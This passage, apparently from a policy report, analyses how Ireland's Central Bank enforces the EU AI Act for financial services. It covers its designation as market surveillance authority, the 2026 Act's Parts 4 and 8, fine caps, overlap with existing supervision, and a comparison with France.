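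The consumer groups seem to have the stronger argument on motor insurance. Drivers are legally required to have it, and in much of rural Ireland a person who cannot afford to insure a car will struggle to get to work. The same kind of exclusion put credit and life insurance on the list. Including motor pricing is not an obvious choice, because it would bring many more models under the Act and drivers would pay part of the cost through their premiums. The EU would not need a new law, however, since the Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act if they pose a comparable risk.

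## The Central Bank as market surveillance authority and financial supervisor

The Central Bank will enforce these duties because Article 74(6) of the AI Act gives the job to the existing financial supervisor. According to Recital 158, banks and insurers already follow governance and risk management rules that also apply to their AI, and the EU wanted one authority to enforce both those rules and the Act. It also expected supervisors to build AI checks into their existing inspections.

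Article 74(6) applies only where an AI system's use is "in direct connection" with a financial service. Scoring a mortgage applicant plainly meets this test. If the same bank uses AI to screen job applicants, that system is also high-risk, because employment is one of the areas in Annex III. But hiring staff is not a financial service, so a different regulator would be responsible for it, and the bank would have two AI regulators.

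Ireland did not use the option in Article 74(7) to pick another authority. The same paragraph requires national authorities in the euro area's system of banking supervision to tell the ECB without delay about any finding that could matter to the ECB's work. For example, the Central Bank might find that one of the largest Irish banks trained its mortgage model on too few cases of default. The model may be unfair to some applicants, which is the Central Bank's concern under the AI Act. It may also underestimate the bank's losses, which matters to the ECB because it decides how much capital the bank needs.

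### Checking a product and supervising a firm

A market surveillance authority checks whether a product, such as an AI system, meets the legal requirements. If it does not, the authority orders the company to fix or withdraw it, normally within fifteen working days at most. The authority does not need to judge whether the company is well run.

A financial supervisor focuses on the firm. It deals with the same bank for decades and judges whether its managers understand and control its risks. It often tolerates a weakness for a while if the bank has a credible plan to correct it.

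Financial supervision and the AI Act can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If a bank's credit model is unreliable for self-employed people, a supervisor might be satisfied if the bank knows this, sends those applications to a loan officer and holds some extra capital. Under the AI Act, the model itself has to meet the requirements on data and accuracy, so careful management may not be enough. Conversely, a badly run bank can buy a model that complies fully. The Central Bank has long experience of judging firms but much less of judging products.

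### Prohibited practices and chatbots

The Central Bank's remit was initially narrower than it is now. The Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025) designated it only for Article 74(6), so it had no role in enforcing the bans on certain AI practices, although they already applied to banks.

The minister changed this with a second set of regulations, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), which took effect on 31 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Make a Complaint against a Regulated Financial Services Provider* page states that the bank is now the market surveillance authority for "certain prohibited practices" as well as certain high-risk systems, but only where a firm it regulates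 uses them to deliver a regulated financial service. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so the prohibitions will probably make up most of the bank's AI Act enforcement until then.

It is unclear which authority supervises ordinary chatbots. The Central Bank of Ireland does not list the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine, as part of its remit, yet the 2026 Act allows it to fine firms for breaching them. This power may cover only systems the Central Bank already supervises for another reason, such as an assistant that interviews loan applicants and then scores them. For a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours and card fees, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) seems the more natural authority, because the Act gives it power to investigate breaches of Article 50. Banks would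 benefit if the authorities settled this publicly, as the duties already apply and nearly every large bank has a chatbot.

### Part 8 of the 2026 Act

Part 8 has six short sections, 128 to 133. Section 128 only defines terms. Section 129 has the largest effect, as it stops Parts 5, 6 and 7 of the Act from applying to the Central Bank.

Those parts contain the enforcement system that most of the other regulators use. Under Part 5, their officers can enter premises, order a company to correct a breach, ban a system with immediate effect, and seize or destroy a dangerous product. Part 6 sends contested cases to an independent adjudicator, and Part 7 sets criminal penalties, up to €250,000 or five years in prison for the most serious offences. The Central Bank instead relies on its own powers to inspect firms and give them directions, and on its administrative sanctions procedure under the Central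 Bank Act 1942.

Sections 130 and 132 connect the AI Act to that procedure. Section 130 adds the AI Act to a list of EU laws in the 1942 Act. Section 132 adds Part 4 of the 2026 Act to the schedule of laws whose breach can lead to sanctions. According to the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the purpose is to bring AI Act breaches within the Central Bank's existing framework.

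In that procedure, Central Bank investigators first gather evidence and write a report. If the case continues, an inquiry decides whether the firm broke the rules and what the sanction should be. The firm can settle instead, and most firms do. It can also appeal to a specialist tribunal, and the High Court has to confirm a sanction before it takes effect.

Section 131 loosens the Central Bank's duty of confidentiality about the banks it supervises by adding an exception to those listed in section 33AK of the 1942 Act. The new exception allows the Central Bank to disclose information for any purpose connected with its work as a market surveillance authority. Without it, the Central Bank might have found a discriminatory model and been unable to discuss it with the equality or data protection authorities.

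### The powers in Part 4

Part 4 of the 2026 Act still applies to the Central Bank and includes several powers that financial supervisors do not normally have.

Section 58 entitles the Central Bank to a provider's documentation and the data sets used to train and test a high-risk system. The Central Bank can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies and if tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. This order makes sense because the code of a machine-learning model often reveals little about why the model rejects particular people, whereas the training data may show that it was trained on very few people like them.

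Section 61 lets anyone complain about a breach of the AI Act. The Central Bank must assess each complaint and take it into account in its surveillance, but it may then take no further action. It directs people with AI complaints to the AI Office of Ireland's contact form and says it generally does not investigate individual consumer complaints about firms. A borrower who wants her own case put right must go first to her bank and then to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman.

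Section 53 lists the Ombudsman among the bodies that protect fundamental rights, along with the Data Protection Commission, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and several others. If the documents about a high-risk system are not enough to determine whether it has infringed someone's rights, any of these bodies can ask the Central Bank to organise a technical test. The Central Bank must consider the request and reply with what it proposes to do. If it agrees that a test is necessary, it must share the results. The Ombudsman could therefore find out whether a lender's model treats women or older people worse, even if it has no data scientists.

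Part 4 also requires the Central Bank to share some information with the AI Office, including reports of serious incidents and the fundamental-rights assessments that banks submit. The Central Bank may sign cooperation agreements with other authorities that allow one authority to leave a matter to another. An agreement with the Data Protection Commission would be sensible because credit-scoring cases will nearly always involve personal data.

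The drafting leaves the Central Bank with two problems when access to data or code is refused. Section 58 makes refusal an offence, but the penalty (a fine of up to €5,000 or six months in prison) and the regulators' power to prosecute are both in Part 7, which section 129 disapplies for the Central Bank. The Central Bank would presumably treat a refusal as a breach of Part 4 and use its sanctions procedure instead.

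The 1942 Act procedure should work against a bank that built its own model. It is much less certain to work against a software company that sold a model to a bank, because the procedure exists for regulated financial firms and the people who run them. Section 133 lists breaches by providers, importers and distributors, but no wording in it extends the procedure to companies without a financial licence. A supplier facing a large fine would very likely raise this in court. The Central Bank could still act indirectly, by pressing the bank to stop using a model whose supplier will not cooperate. But most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, so the gap is serious if the courts read the law narrowly.

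### How large the fines could be

Section 133 allows the Central Bank to impose the fines in Article 99 of the AI Act. For a large firm, each cap is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The right-hand column shows the caps for a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, assuming both laws count turnover in the same way.

| Type of breach | Cap | Maximum for the bank |
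|---|---|---|
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, and the transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
| Existing cap under the 1942 Act | €10 million or 10% | €200 million |

The AI Act's caps are lower than the Central Bank's existing one, but in section 133 the Oireachtas added the new fines to the existing sanctions. Read literally, the section would allow a bank that misused a credit-scoring model to be fined up to €60 million under the AI Act and €200 million under the 1942 Act, or €260 million in total. A fine near that total seems unlikely, because Article 99(7) requires the Central Bank to consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and any other fines for the same conduct, and the High Court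 can refuse to confirm a disproportionate sanction. By comparison, the Central Bank fined Bank of Ireland €100.5 million in 2022 over tracker mortgages, whose interest rate follows the ECB's.

The AI Act caps fines for small firms at the lower of the two figures. A start-up lender with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000 at the 3% level. Its cap under the 1942 Act would still be €10 million, more than sixteen times as much, so the AI Act's lower cap protects small financial firms less than it appears to.

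Section 133's list of breaches also includes a deployer's duties under Article 26, such as human oversight, but surprisingly omits the fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27 and a rejected applicant's right to an explanation in Article 86. Article 99's list omits both too. A bank that never carried out the assessment would not face the 3% fine for that failure alone, even though the assessment is the AI Act's main requirement for deployers on discrimination. Under the CCPC's part of the 2026 Act, however, a breach of Article 27 is an infringement that the CCPC can investigate.

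### Supervision already in place

The Central Bank can act on a bad credit model before December 2027. Existing rules already cover many of the risks of AI, as the Bank argued in its 2026 outlook.

The Individual Accountability Framework has required banks and insurers to document their senior executives' responsibilities since July 2024. Each executive has to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area, and the Central Bank can fine an individual up to €1 million. If nobody checked a scoring model before it went into use, the Central Bank can use these documents to identify the executive responsible.

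The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. It requires a bank to keep a register of its technology suppliers, include certain rights in its contracts with them, and report major IT incidents. For services that support important functions, these rights include inspecting the supplier and ending the contract in an orderly way. DORA covers whether systems work and stay secure, so a model that works reliably and securely but discriminates would not breach it. But the contractual rights could help a bank get the information it will need about a model under the AI Act.

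The revised Consumer Protection Code, which has applied since March 2026, addresses the harm that borrowers might suffer most directly. Firms must act in their customers' interests and treat them fairly, whatever technology they use. The Code also covers firms that the AI Act barely regulates, such as motor insurers.

These rules let the Central Bank ask most of the important questions about a model. They do not specify how a firm should test for bias or what documentation it should keep, and they give the Central Bank no direct right to an outside supplier's training data.

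### Whether the financial supervisor is the right choice

Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of parliament, that the Irish government chose its distributed model to use the knowledge of existing regulators. This argument is strong in finance because Central Bank staff already know how lenders make decisions and can see when a firm's description of its model does not match its lending. A new AI regulator would need years to learn this and would have to ask banks for much of the information that the Central Bank already holds.

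Firms also gain from having one point of contact, but the benefit is limited. A bank will deal with the Central Bank about its credit model, but with another regulator about its recruitment software and with the Data Protection Commission about personal data. A customer whose loan is rejected has at least three places to complain.

Skills are a bigger worry. A supervisor who checks whether a model predicts defaults accurately may not be able to check whether it discriminates, which requires different data and some knowledge of equality law. Lynch and Davis note that the AI Act obliges member states to give their authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". Part 8 contains nothing on staff or money. The AI Office is supposed to help regulators find technical expertise, but it is new and has to compete with banks and AI companies for the same people.

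The most fundamental objection is that the Central Bank has conflicting aims. It wants banks to be safe, and a model that avoids risky borrowers makes a bank safer even if it shuts out a group of people who would mostly have repaid. An authority concerned only with rights would not face this conflict. The Central Bank must also protect consumers, but its record is mixed. In the tracker mortgage scandal, lenders wrongly denied more than 40,000 customers a cheaper rate or overcharged them. Many of the errors dated from around the financial crisis, but the Central Bank did not begin its full examination until 2015. It then forced lenders to compensate customers and imposed very large fines. This suggests that it is willing to punish banks for harming consumers but can be slow to notice the harm, and AI is likely to make it harder to notice.

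On balance, the choice seems right, because the rights bodies can demand documents and request tests, which partly makes up for the Central Bank's blind spots. This depends on those bodies using their powers and on the Central Bank agreeing to run the tests.

Critics can also point to uneven procedures. Most regulators send AI Act cases to an independent adjudicator, whom the AI Office assigns from a numbered register. At the CCPC, a panel of at least three of its own members decides, while the Central Bank holds an inquiry. A court must confirm any fine under all three routes, which limits the unfairness. However, a bank faces the extra 10% cap, while directors of companies in other sectors can face criminal liability under Part 7. Two firms could therefore face quite different treatment for the same conduct with similar software because one of them offers loans.

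In 2024 the Irish Financial Services Appeals Tribunal found that the Central Bank had treated a candidate for fund directorships unfairly when it refused to approve the appointments. The Central Bank then asked Andrea Enria, formerly the ECB's top banking supervisor, to review how it assesses people for senior roles, and it accepted his recommendations. The case is limited evidence of how an AI case would go, because it concerned a decision about one person's career and the sanctions procedure is separate. But any bank facing a fine of tens of millions will examine the procedure closely. An AI case would depend on technical evidence that the firm understands better than the regulator, and the firm must be able to see and challenge the tests behind the accusation.

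France has made much the same choice. Under a plan the French government published in September 2025, the ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor attached to the Banque de France, would oversee AI in credit scoring and in life and health insurance. The ACPR had already proposed, in a 2020 discussion paper, judging financial algorithms on their data management, performance, stability and explainability. It suggested that the depth of explanation should depend on who needs it and how much is at stake. For example, a customer might need a short reason for a refusal, while an auditor might need to reproduce the result. Similar guidance would be useful to Irish banks too.
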